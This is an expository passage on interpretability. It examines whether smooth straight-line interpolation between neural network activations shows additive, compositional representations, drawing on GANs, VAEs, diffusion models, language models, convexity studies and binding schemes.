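# Using activation interpolation as a test of whether internal representations are compositional

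## What interpolation between activations is

Activation interpolation is a way to study what a neural network has learned. An experimenter moves in small steps from one of the network's internal states to another and looks at the network's output at each step. If the two states come from two photographs of a face, the outputs might show the head turning gradually from left to right. They might instead show a blur, or stay close to the first photograph and then switch abruptly to the second. Researchers have often interpreted the gradual turn as a sign that the network builds its representations from reusable parts, such as pose and hair colour, and the blur or abrupt switch as a sign that it does not.

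A network's internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers. Each layer computes a new vector from the one before it, and the vector at a given layer for a given input is an *activation*. A language model has one vector at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word), so each activation also belongs to a position in the text. A *latent* is the vector from which a generative model produces an output. The *readout* turns a vector into something a person can inspect. It is usually the rest of the network, but sometimes it is a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activation. A *factor* is a property of the input that can vary independently of other properties, such as colour, shape or weekday.

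### Where the vectors sit in four kinds of model

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the simplest case. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two networks against each other in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The generator G takes a vector of random noise z and computes an output G(z). The discriminator estimates the probability that an example came from the training data and not from G. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting G to make the discriminator err. Interpolation uses only the trained generator. The generator in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) turns 100 random numbers, layer by layer, into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. An experimenter can choose z, which is called the latent, or overwrite the activation at any layer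 between z and the picture. A GAN has no way to compute z from a picture, so anyone who wants to interpolate between two real pictures must first search for the latents whose outputs come closest to them.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has that route. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), an encoder turns an input into a mean μ and a spread σ, the model draws a code z = μ + σε using fresh noise ε, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of the input. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its distribution over codes strays from a fixed prior, normally a bell curve centred on zero. The penalty matters for interpolation because it discourages the codes from collapsing into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. Nothing in a plain autoencoder prevents this collapse, as *Mathematics of Data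 Science* (2026) points out.

Diffusion models produce an image by gradually removing noise. The model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) does this in 1,000 steps, and one can intervene at several points in the process. To interpolate, that paper adds noise to two real images, mixes the noisy versions linearly, and runs the remaining denoising steps on the mixture. These steps involve fresh randomness, so one mixture can lead to many images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced a sampling procedure that can do without this randomness. The starting noise then determines the final image and serves as a latent, much like z in a GAN. One can also run the process backwards to find the noise that reproduces a given photograph, as *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) does before interpolating between real images.

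Latent diffusion, the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), adds an autoencoder and denoises its compressed codes instead of pixels. *What the DAAM* (2022) lists the three components: a text encoder that turns the prompt into word vectors, a denoising network (a U-Net), and a VAE that decodes the finished code into an image. The word vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers, where each region of the image draws on the relevant parts of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder 123 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). "Interpolating in a diffusion model" can therefore mean mixing the starting noise, the half-denoised codes, the word vectors or the U-Net's activations, and there is no reason to expect all four to give the same result.

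A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text. At each position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position is a natural place to intervene because only it has access to the whole prompt. The experimenter overwrites the residual stream at that position after a chosen layer, then lets the later layers run.

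The language model differs from the other three in that its activations during training come only from actual text. A GAN's generator trains on noise from a continuous distribution, so it has trained on points between any two latents, or at least near them. The VAE's decoder has had similar training, and the diffusion model has trained on inputs at every noise level. The language model's training does not reward sensible output halfway between the activations of two sentences, so if such output appears, it needs some other explanation.

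### One interpolation, step by step

One experiment in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates every part of the procedure. It uses Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers.

1. Run the model on "The house at the end of the street was very" and record the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call this vector A.
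2. Run it on "The house at the end of the street was in" and record the vector at the same layer and position. Call this one B.
3. Choose a number t between 0 and 1 and form the mixture (1-t)A + tB.
4. Run the first prompt again, put the mixture in A's place after the first layer, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Read the output, and repeat for other values of t. Janiak and colleagues used 50, evenly spaced.

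The points (1-t)A + tB, for t from 0 to 1, make up the *straight-line path*. The arithmetic applies to each number in the vectors separately. If A were (2, 0, 1) and B were (0, 4, 1), the point a quarter of the way along would be (1.5, 1, 1). The third number doesn't change because it is the same in A and B. The vectors in Qwen2-0.5B have 896 numbers each.

Janiak and colleagues measured the output in two ways. They measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved from its value in an unaltered run on the first prompt. They also tracked the scores of each prompt's most likely continuation, "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. For this pair of prompts, both measures stayed nearly flat near the two ends of the path and changed sharply in between.

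In step 4, the two prompts share every token but the last, so at t = 1 the altered run is identical to an ordinary run on the second prompt. This isn't true of unrelated prompts, because the later layers still use the earlier words of the first prompt. At t = 1, the run then pairs B's vector with A's context, a combination that real text might never produce.

The same mixture can be written as A + t(B - A), which shows how interpolation resembles *steering*. An experimenter adds a steering vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes one by subtracting the activation for a prompt such as "hate" from the activation for "love". Interpolation adds up to all of the difference B - A to A itself, so the result lies between A and B. Steering usually adds the difference to the activations of a third text,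 at a strength the experimenter chooses.

Interpolating a model's *weights* is a different operation. The weights are the parameters learned in training, and they define the function the network computes. Mixing two sets of weights therefore produces a new network, whereas mixing two activations leaves the network unchanged and feeds part of it an unusual vector. For example, *GAN Memory with No Forgetting* (2020) trained one set of parameters on flowers and another on cats, then interpolated between the two generative processes and obtained a smooth series of images. The series is evidence about how the two trained models relate to each other, but not about how either of them represents a particular flower.

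### Why smooth paths looked like evidence

The first reason was a worry that a generative model that produces convincing pictures might just be reproducing memorised training examples. Radford and colleagues proposed checking for this by walking through the latent space. Sharp transitions would be a sign of memorisation, whereas meaningful changes, such as objects appearing in or vanishing from a room, would suggest that the model had learned "relevant and interesting representations".

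Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, explained how interpolation can reveal whether a model has memorised its training data. They wanted to share synthetic records of intensive-care patients without leaking the real ones. If the model has memorised, most points in latent space map to a training example or close to one. Along a path between two latents, the output should then look like the nearest stored example, with little variation, until the path reaches the region of the next example and the output switches. If the model has instead learned the general shape of the data, there is no such reason to expect a switch.

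Hyland and colleagues tested this on a GAN that generates smooth random curves. They took two training curves, searched for the latents that best reproduced them, and generated outputs along the straight line between those latents. The curves changed in clear increments from one end to the other, though they judged this by eye from one example on a toy dataset. They also compared how closely the generator could reproduce training examples and held-out ones, and found no significant difference.

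Even if the argument does rule out memorisation, which is a separate question, its reach is limited. A generator is a differentiable function, so its output never jumps, and "sharp" is always a matter of degree. More importantly, the argument only distinguishes memorising from not memorising. A network could pass the test with a smooth function that has no separable parts, so showing that it isn't a lookup table doesn't show that it is built from reusable parts. People often made that further inference without saying so.

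Work on language models arrived at a similar expectation from a claim about geometry. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put it in one formula, which with x for the input text reads

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

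Here f(x) is the activation, zᵢ(x) is the value of feature i (such as how positive the sentiment is, or whether the text is a question), and aᵢ is a fixed vector for that feature. If there is one such vector for each value of each factor, the formula describes an *additive code*. Moving in a straight line between two activations then changes only the features that differ between them, which is why a smooth path looked like confirmation of such a code.

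The formula does not guarantee that a simple linear probe can recover each feature. Garg and colleagues call this further property linear accessibility, and call the formula itself linear representation. Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once. With a non-linear decoder, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, but with linear probes the number required grows roughly with the square of k. An activation can therefore be a sum of features that no linear readout can separate. Since we always observe an interpolated activation through some readout, an uneven output may come from the sum or from the readout.

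*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The hypothesis can be read as a claim about all features or only some. The first reading already has counterexamples, including days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle, while the second is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, and to state whether it concerns how a representation is formed or how it is used. Interpolation is an intervention, so when the rest of the network is the readout, it tests how later layers use a vector, which is not quite the same as testing how the vector is formed.

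Representations can also be built from parts in ways other than a plain sum. Under the general definition in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019), a representation is compositional if the structure of the input determines it, with the representations of the parts combining to give that of the whole. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a sum of one vector for 2, one for 1 and one for 7 cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They fix this by binding each item to its position, multiplying the two vectors (a tensor product) before summing. Straight-line interpolation is the natural test for the additive code, which is the simplest of these schemes.

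### The question

Before asking whether a coherent straight-line path shows that a representation is built from parts, and whether a broken path shows that it is not, we need to define "coherent". An output on the path is coherent if it is valid in itself, changes gradually, lies between the endpoints in meaning, and keeps what the endpoints have in common. Each criterion needs its own score because an output can meet one and fail another. For example, a face may change very gradually along the path but be too blurred to be valid.

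The VAE's training objective pulls codes together and trains the decoder to handle noise around each one. This makes valid, gradual outputs between neighbouring codes more likely, whether or not the model represents colour and shape with separate vectors.

The weekdays illustrate the opposite case. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that straight lines between the activations for two days cut across the inside of the circle, and that the output probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) instead moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed fast in the gaps, as if the model had seven separate states and nothing meaningful in between. Yet in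 the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, the clock time mentioned in a sentence shifts the activation in a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. This is consistent with the model storing the day and the hour as separate parts, though it does not prove that the code is additive. Interpolating between Monday and Tuesday does not reveal this separation.

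## What a compositional representation predicts about a straight line

An additive code constrains the points between two activations, and the constraints take only a few lines to derive. Write an input as a list of factor values, c = (c₁, …, cₖ), for example (red, circle). With uᵢ(cᵢ) as the vector for value cᵢ of factor i, an additive code satisfies

h(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

for every combination of values. Red must therefore contribute the same vector to a circle as to a square. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove an equivalent condition that is easier to check: the difference between two inputs' vectors doesn't depend on anything the inputs have in common. Turning a circle into a square has to move the vector by the same distance in the same direction, whether the object is red or blue.

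Additivity is a demanding condition. Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects, and 16 arbitrary vectors in a large space usually span 16 dimensions, but if the code is additive they span at most seven. In general, the limit is 1 + (n₁ − 1) + … + (nₖ − 1), where nᵢ is the number of values of factor i. The individual terms are not unique, because adding any vector to all the colour terms and subtracting it from all the shape terms leaves every sum unchanged. Only differences between terms of the same factor, such as u(blue) − u(red), are well defined, and these differences determine the direction of a straight line between two objects.

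Trager and colleagues looked for additive codes in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space. For a model of this type, caption vectors that vary in colour and object are additive exactly when the model treats colour and object as independent, given any image. This is roughly true of red cars and blue cars, but it fails for "a green house", where "house" changes what "green" means. Averaging gives the closest additive approximation, with the vector for "green" computed from all the captions that contain the word. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in various conditions, they replaced 28,175 caption vectors with 360 such averages, and the share of images for which CLIP picked the right attribute and object rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The approximation evidently loses little that the task needs, although the test is not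 a demanding one, because CLIP is nearly always wrong even with the original vectors.

### Three consequences for the line

Take two inputs c and c′ with activations A = h(c) and B = h(c′), and sort the factors into those that the inputs share and those in which they differ. The straight-line path becomes

(1−t)A + tB = Σ uᵢ(cᵢ) over shared factors + Σ [(1−t)uᵢ(cᵢ) + t uᵢ(c′ᵢ)] over differing factors

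The first sum does not contain t, so any factor the endpoints share stays fixed along the whole line. Between a red circle and a red square, for example, the colour term is u(red) at every point. An output computed from the vector can still change. The score from a linear probe for redness stays constant only if moving in the direction u(square) − u(circle) has no effect on it. If there is even a slight effect, the score rises or falls in proportion to t, although the colour term is fixed.

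In the second sum, each differing factor moves along the straight line between its two vectors. Additivity doesn't constrain what lies on that line. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives additive codes from the ability to handle new combinations, but even its theorem doesn't constrain how the vectors for red and blue relate to each other. If a network stores brightness levels in order along a line, the midpoint of dark and bright will be medium brightness. If it stores animal species at the corners of an irregular shape, the point halfway from cat to horse may be one that no input ever produces. The output there will be sensible only if the readout tolerates unfamiliar vectors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an example of meaningful intermediate values. If a model placed "midnight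 on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it represents time continuously and not just as a collection of days.

The readout can also make a steady movement look like a jump, even if the vectors are perfectly additive. Suppose the readout computes a linear score for red and another for blue, then turns them into probabilities with a softmax (it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials). Along the line, the gap between the scores (red minus blue) falls steadily from g to −g. The probability of red drops from 90% to 10% as the gap goes from 2.2 to −2.2. That drop takes up 44% of the path when g = 5 but only about 4% when g = 50, where a plot of the output will be nearly flat on both sides of a steep drop.

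The third consequence involves two lines. One runs from a red circle to a blue square, the other from a red square to a blue circle. The midpoint of the first is

½[u(red) + u(circle)] + ½[u(blue) + u(square)]

and the midpoint of the second is

½[u(red) + u(square)] + ½[u(blue) + u(circle)]

These are the same four vectors in a different order, so the midpoints coincide. At any other t, the corresponding points on the two lines differ by (1−2t)[u(circle) − u(square)]. The four activations are the corners of a parallelogram, and the two lines are its diagonals, which bisect each other.

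This *equal-midpoint identity* is a much better test than the other two. Every additive code satisfies it, and a code is additive if it satisfies the identity for every pair of values of every two factors, whatever the remaining factors are. The test doesn't need a readout, because four recorded activations are enough to compute both midpoints and the distance between them. One can also test the identity by comparing outputs, which should be the same at the two midpoints for any readout. In a language model, this comparison requires the rest of the prompt to be the same in both runs. Identical outputs are weaker evidence than identical vectors, since a readout may be insensitive to the direction in which the midpoints differ.

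### Thorpe's colours and shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe drew several ways in which a handful of neurons, each either on or off, could represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses these drawings to separate two ideas that often share a name. A *local* code has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, had described this scheme, with one computing element per entity, as the most straightforward. A *compositional* code, which Thorpe called semi-local, has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle turns on two neurons. With two colours and two shapes, both codes need four neurons, which makes them easy to compare.

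| | Local code: neurons for red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | Compositional code: neurons for red, blue, circle, square |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue square | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Midpoint of these two | ½, 0, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Red square | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Midpoint of these two | 0, ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |

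The compositional code is additive, so its midpoints coincide. In the local code, the midpoints are a distance of 1 apart, compared with 1.41 between the objects themselves. Yet a single line through the local code still looks good, because one neuron fades out at a constant rate as another fades in. If the readout draws each object in proportion to its neuron's activation, the result is a smooth cross-fade.

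Linear probes don't distinguish the two codes either. In the local code, a probe for "red" can add up the neurons for red circle and red square. Its score falls evenly from 1 to 0 on the way from a red circle to a blue square, and stays at 1 between a red circle and a red square. By this measure, the local code satisfies the first two predictions as well as the compositional code does. In a similar point about probes in general, Olah notes that a probe would find "red" in the local code, although it seems wrong to credit that code with a red feature.

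A linear readout can select any set of objects from a local code, but only some sets from a compositional one. Olah's example is a neuron in the next layer that fires for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. This is impossible in an additive code because the two pairs of objects have the same midpoint (the equal-midpoint identity). Any linear score therefore has the same average over both pairs, so it cannot be high for both members of one and low for both members of the other.

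A *dense* code is at the other extreme. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns, enough to give each combination of four colours and four shapes its own arbitrarily assigned pattern. Olah remarks that such a code generally can't represent objects "between" its features, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Suppose a red circle has the pattern 0001 and a blue square 0110. Their midpoint is (0, ½, ½, ½), which is also the midpoint of three other pairs: 0000 and 0111, 0010 and 0101, and 0011 and 0100. Those six patterns could represent any of the other objects, such as a green star or a white triangle. A readout that turned the midpoint into a purple rounded square would therefore do the same halfway between three unrelated pairs of objects.

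The arbitrary assignment, more than the small number of neurons, keeps this code from being additive. If two of the four neurons encode the colour and the other two encode the shape, the code is additive again, with equal midpoints for every pair of colours and every pair of shapes. Colours 01 and 10 still have the same midpoint as colours 00 and 11, so a point between two colours remains ambiguous. Thorpe's semi-distributed code is a compromise of this sort, in which neurons A and B together might represent green, and D and E together might represent square. Olah sees this as part of a general trade-off, in which a network with m on-off neurons can store either about m features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never combine and need a non-linear readout to retrieve.

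### A broken line in an additive code, and a smooth one without it

The weekdays give a less artificial example of an additive code with a bad line. If the seven days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and the hour contributes a separate vector perpendicular to the plane of the circle, then the sum is an additive code. A line from Monday at nine to Thursday at nine keeps the hour fixed, and the line from Monday at nine to Thursday at five has the same midpoint as the line from Monday at five to Thursday at nine.

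In the day component alone, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, about 154 degrees, so their midpoint lies cos 77° ≈ 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The distance is 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and 0.90 for Monday and Tuesday. The Monday–Thursday midpoint still points in the right direction, between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the readout scores each day by the dot product with its vector, the top-scoring day changes in the correct order, from Monday to Tuesday at t = 0.36, to Wednesday at 0.5 and to Thursday at 0.64. But the scores are weak at the midpoint, where all seven lie between −0.22 and 0.20, whereas at Tuesday itself they range from −0.90 to 1.

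How much this matters depends on how the network uses a vector's length. Anthropic's notes define a representation as linear if features combine by addition and a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. The definition allows features with several dimensions, such as a circle, provided that changes in meaning are changes of angle. Under this definition, the midpoint represents a time between Tuesday and Wednesday at about a fifth of the usual strength, while a path around the arc would keep the strength constant. If instead the later layers have only received vectors near the circle, they may respond unpredictably to a point near its centre, and the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues found on straight lines between weekdays would be unsurprising. Neither outcome is evidence against the claim that the day and the hour are separate parts.

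The opposite case needs a code that interpolates well without being additive. One with two numbers will do. Let x be the colour, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and y the shape, from 0 for a circle to 1 for a square. Store the object as

h = (x, y(1 + x))

so that the second number mixes shape with colour. The decoder recovers colour as the first number, and shape as the second number divided by one plus the first. It is smooth over the whole range.

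A red circle has the code (0, 0) and a blue square has the code (1, 2). The point halfway between them, (0.5, 1), decodes to a colour midway between red and blue and a shape two-thirds of the way from a circle to a square. At any point on any line in this code, the decoded shape is a weighted average of the shapes at the two ends, and the weight shifts steadily from one end to the other. The code therefore meets all four criteria for a coherent output: every output is a valid object, the outputs change gradually, they lie between the endpoints, and any colour or shape that the endpoints share stays the same.

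The other diagonal shows that the code isn't additive. A red square has the code (0, 1) and a blue circle (1, 0). At their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the decoder produces a shape only one-third of the way to a square. The midpoints of the two diagonals are 0.5 apart. Turning a circle into a square moves the vector by 1 if the object is red and by 2 if it is blue, so the four objects form the corners of a trapezium, not a parallelogram. One might still call the code compositional in a looser sense, since a simple rule builds it from colour and shape, but examining lines one at a time would not reveal that the rule isn't a sum.

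### Convex regions

Convexity is an older reason to care about what lies between two representations, and it is easy to confuse with composition. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, those people learn without much instruction, are convex regions in the space of human mental representations. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If robins and eagles are both birds, everything between them should be too. One argument for this proposal is that people may classify things by their similarity to a prototype, and assigning each point to its nearest prototype always divides a space into convex regions. Another is that convexity lets a learner extend a concept from a few examples to everything between them. However, Hernández Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that requiring convexity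 causes problems within Gärdenfors's own theory.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in networks for five kinds of data: photographs in 1,000 classes, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, readings from wrist-worn motion sensors, and images of blood cells. One of their two scores uses interpolation. They sampled pairs of inputs that the network assigned to the same class, took ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two activations at a given layer, and passed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the fraction of points that the network still assigns to that class. To get class predictions from a network without fine-tuning, they trained a linear layer on top of it.

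For the other score, they used only activations from the data. They connected each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that also belong to the class. It comes closer to testing whether a concept is convex along the representation manifold, which may bend, so the two scores can disagree. For example, a class made of two distant clusters may be convex in the straight-line sense but have no path between the clusters through its own members.

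Convexity was common in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally increased it. Random labels would give a path score of about 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.001 for the photographs. All the measured scores were significantly higher than this baseline. In the motion-sensor network, about 80% of the points on straight lines stayed in their class even at the first layer that Tětková and colleagues examined.

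At the last layer, the straight-line score is always 100% because the classifier is linear. It computes a linear score for each class and picks the highest. On a line between two activations, each class's score is a mixture of its scores at the two ends, in the same proportions as the vectors. If "dog" beats every other class at both ends, it therefore beats them everywhere in between. This holds whatever the network has learned, even with random weights, so finding "dog" all the way between two dogs at this layer only confirms a property of linear classifiers.

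Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity helps learning by comparing each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the share of its members that the fine-tuned network recognised. The correlation was 0.22 for the path score and 0.24 for the straight-line score, each with a margin of 0.06. The two scores correlated with each other at 0.57. When the work appeared in *Nature Communications*, Jensen (2025) announced in *Peeking inside AI brains* that more convex regions make a model learn a given task better. The correlations in the 2023 preprint would account for only 5 or 6% of the variation between classes, and they don't show which way the causation runs. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also reports a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behaviour in vision transformers.

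Convexity does not show whether the representation has parts, because it is a property of one region, whereas additivity relates the vectors of different combinations. In the local code above, the region in which red outweighs blue is convex, but the code fails the equal-midpoint test. The weekday code is additive even though the set of points near the circle is not convex, since the line from Monday to Thursday passes through the empty middle.

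People probably confuse convexity with compositionality because convex concepts do combine in one respect. The overlap of two convex regions is convex, so if the regions for "red" and "circle" are convex, the region for "red circle" is too. (The region for "red or circle" need not be.) But this is a fact about combining labels, and it holds whether the network stores red circles as a sum or gives each one an unrelated vector, so long as the regions are convex. The straight-line score covers only one of the four criteria for coherence, whether the output keeps what the endpoints share, and it reduces that to a single class label.

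### Roles, fillers and binding

A plain sum loses the order of its parts, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 get the same vector, and the line between them has no length to interpolate along. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same summed vector as a capybara perched on a duck. A representation that distinguishes the two scenes has to *bind* each animal to its place.

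One way to do so is to multiply the vector of the animal on top by a matrix P and the vector of the animal underneath by another matrix Q, and add the results. If d is the vector for duck and c the vector for capybara, a duck on a capybara is Pd + Qc and a capybara on a duck is Pc + Qd. This code is additive if the factors are "animal on top" and "animal underneath" rather than "contains a duck" and "contains a capybara", so all three predictions apply. The midpoint between the two scenes is ½P(d + c) + ½Q(d + c), which has half of each animal in each place. The midpoint between a duck on a duck and a capybara on a capybara is the same. So a line between the two original scenes need not show the animals gradually changing places, even when the code is perfectly additive.

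Tensor products, which Zhang and McCoy use to bind each number to its position in a sequence, behave the same way as long as the positions are fixed. Each position is a *role*, its content is a *filler*, and the sum of the role-filler products represents the whole sequence. Multiplying this sum by a suitable vector for one role returns that role's filler. Halfway along a line, the result would be an even mixture of the two fillers if the endpoints differ in that role, and the original filler if they don't. Tensor products are also more restrictive than a general additive code, because they must use the same filler vector for "chef" whether it is the subject or the object of a sentence, whereas additivity alone would permit two unrelated vectors.

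Zhang and McCoy fitted such sums to real activations, using sentences in which one person will do something to another. The sums accounted for over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models, and over 60% of the variance in the full-stop activations of three large language models. In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, the sums accounted for an average of 94%, and the decoder gave the correct output 99.97% of the time when the fitted vector replaced the real one. Up to 40% of the variance in the large language models therefore lies outside the sum, so the equal-midpoint identity can hold only approximately in those models.

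They also tested vector analogies, which rearrange the same identity. The vector for 2, 1, 7, minus the one for 3, 1, 0, plus the one for 3, 5, 0, should equal the vector for 2, 5, 7. Moving the subtracted term to the other side and halving both sides turns this into an equality between two midpoints. In the small networks, the correct sequence was the closest candidate to the result 99.2% of the time. This test is more lenient than comparing the midpoints directly, because the result only has to be closer to the correct sequence's vector than to any other candidate's.

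A different kind of binding breaks the identity even though the parts are fully reusable. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the outer product, which combines a colour vector x and a shape vector y into a table xyᵀ of all the products of their entries. Multiplying the table by a known shape's vector recovers the colour vector, up to a scale factor. If all the vectors have length 1, and different colours are at right angles to each other, as are different shapes, then the two midpoints differ by ½[red − blue][circle − square]ᵀ. This difference has length 1, as in the local code. The lengths match because, when each colour and each shape has a single neuron, the table has one entry for each pair and is the same as the local code.

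Under the outer-product code, the midpoint of a red circle and a blue square contains more information than it did under the additive code. Multiplying it by the circle vector gives red at half strength, and multiplying it by the square vector gives blue at half strength. At the midpoint of a blue circle and a red square, the colours are swapped. The outer product therefore preserves which colour belongs to which shape, and a readout that uses this information should produce two faint objects where an additive code might produce one purple square with rounded corners. The two codes make the same prediction along a line on which only one factor changes, because red bound to a mixture of circle and square is the same as a mixture of red circle and red square. Unequal midpoints therefore rule out a sum over colour and shape, but they don't show whether the network has reusable vectors for the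 two.

Some bindings depend on the relation between two vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss evidence that language models link two tokens by giving both a similar identifier in a particular subspace of the residual stream, much as a database links two records by a shared key. The identifiers need not mean anything in themselves, because only their closeness to each other matters. If "red" has an identifier near that of "circle" in one text and near that of "square" in another, then moving along the line between the two activations for "red" moves its identifier from near the circle's to near the square's. The later layers would presumably keep linking red to the circle until the square's identifier was closer, then switch. The output would have a plateau and a jump, even though the activation represented the same red at every step.

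## Choosing the endpoints, the layer, the path and the score

Testing the equal-midpoint identity requires four activations, so two endpoints are not enough. A suitable set of inputs combines two values of one factor with two values of another, such as a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Of the six lines joining them, four change only the colour or only the shape, which makes it easy to check that the other factor stays fixed. The other two change both, and comparing their midpoints tests additivity.

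Many published paths instead join endpoints that share almost nothing, such as two random GAN latents. These pairs are adequate for Hyland and colleagues' question about memorisation, but they leave almost nothing for the path to preserve, so one of the four criteria for a coherent output no longer applies.

### Single activations or averages

A single activation reflects everything about its input, including the wording of the prompt. Averaging over many inputs removes most of the incidental details. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contributed to their vector for Wednesday.

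In a high-dimensional space, individual activations can all lie far from their average, so using the average as an endpoint may give the later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. An average also includes any features correlated with the chosen factor. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average latent of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones, using celebrity photographs in which about 40% of the men and 53% of the women smile. Subtracting this vector from a face removed the smile but also made the face look more male. Duplicating some of the photographs so that smiling was equally common among men and women removed this side effect.

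For a test of additivity, each endpoint should be an average over only those inputs that share the whole combination, such as many pictures of red circles. Adding the average for "red" to the average for "circle" makes the endpoints additive by construction, so their midpoints will coincide whatever the network does.

### Which layer and position

A mixture inserted at an early layer passes through more of the network before the output than one inserted at a late layer. The remaining layers can pull the mixture back towards a familiar state or amplify a small difference, so the same pair of inputs can give a smooth path at one layer and a plateau at another. Wurgaft and colleagues saw steady changes around the circle of weekdays when they intervened at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Gupta and colleagues saw plateaus when they used an early layer of the same model. The choice of layer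 may be one reason for the difference.

Before any interpolation, the experimenter should check that replacing A completely with B changes the output to B's. If it doesn't, the activation there does not control the factor, perhaps because later layers read the factor from another token position. A flat output along the path would then not be evidence about how the model encodes the factor.

In diffusion models, the prompt's word vectors can be a bad place to interpolate, even though mixing them is the obvious way to move between two prompts. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion* that mixing them affects the image only through the cross-attention layers. They then replaced part of the computation behind one generated image with the corresponding part from another. The result closely resembled the second image's layout when they did this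 in the self-attention layers, which pass information between regions of the image, but not when they did it in the cross-attention layers. An erratic layout on a path between two prompts may therefore mean only that word vectors have little control over layout.

### Why a straight line leaves the training region

In a GAN, the experimenter knows exactly which latents the generator received in training, so it is possible to calculate how unusual an interpolated latent is. Let z have D coordinates, each an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is

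‖z‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_D²

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). With D = 512, the squared length is 512 ± 32, and the length is about 22.6 ± 0.7. The spread in length stays at about 0.7 as D grows, so in high dimensions the latents lie in a thin shell around the origin.

The midpoint of two independent latents has coordinates ½zᵢ + ½z′ᵢ. Each coordinate has variance ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the squared length averages 256 and the length is about 16.0, which is 6.6, or about nine standard deviations, below the typical length. For other values of t, the average squared length is D[(1−t)² + t²]. At t = 0.1 the length is already down to 20.5, three standard deviations below typical, so most of the path runs through the nearly empty region enclosed by the shell.

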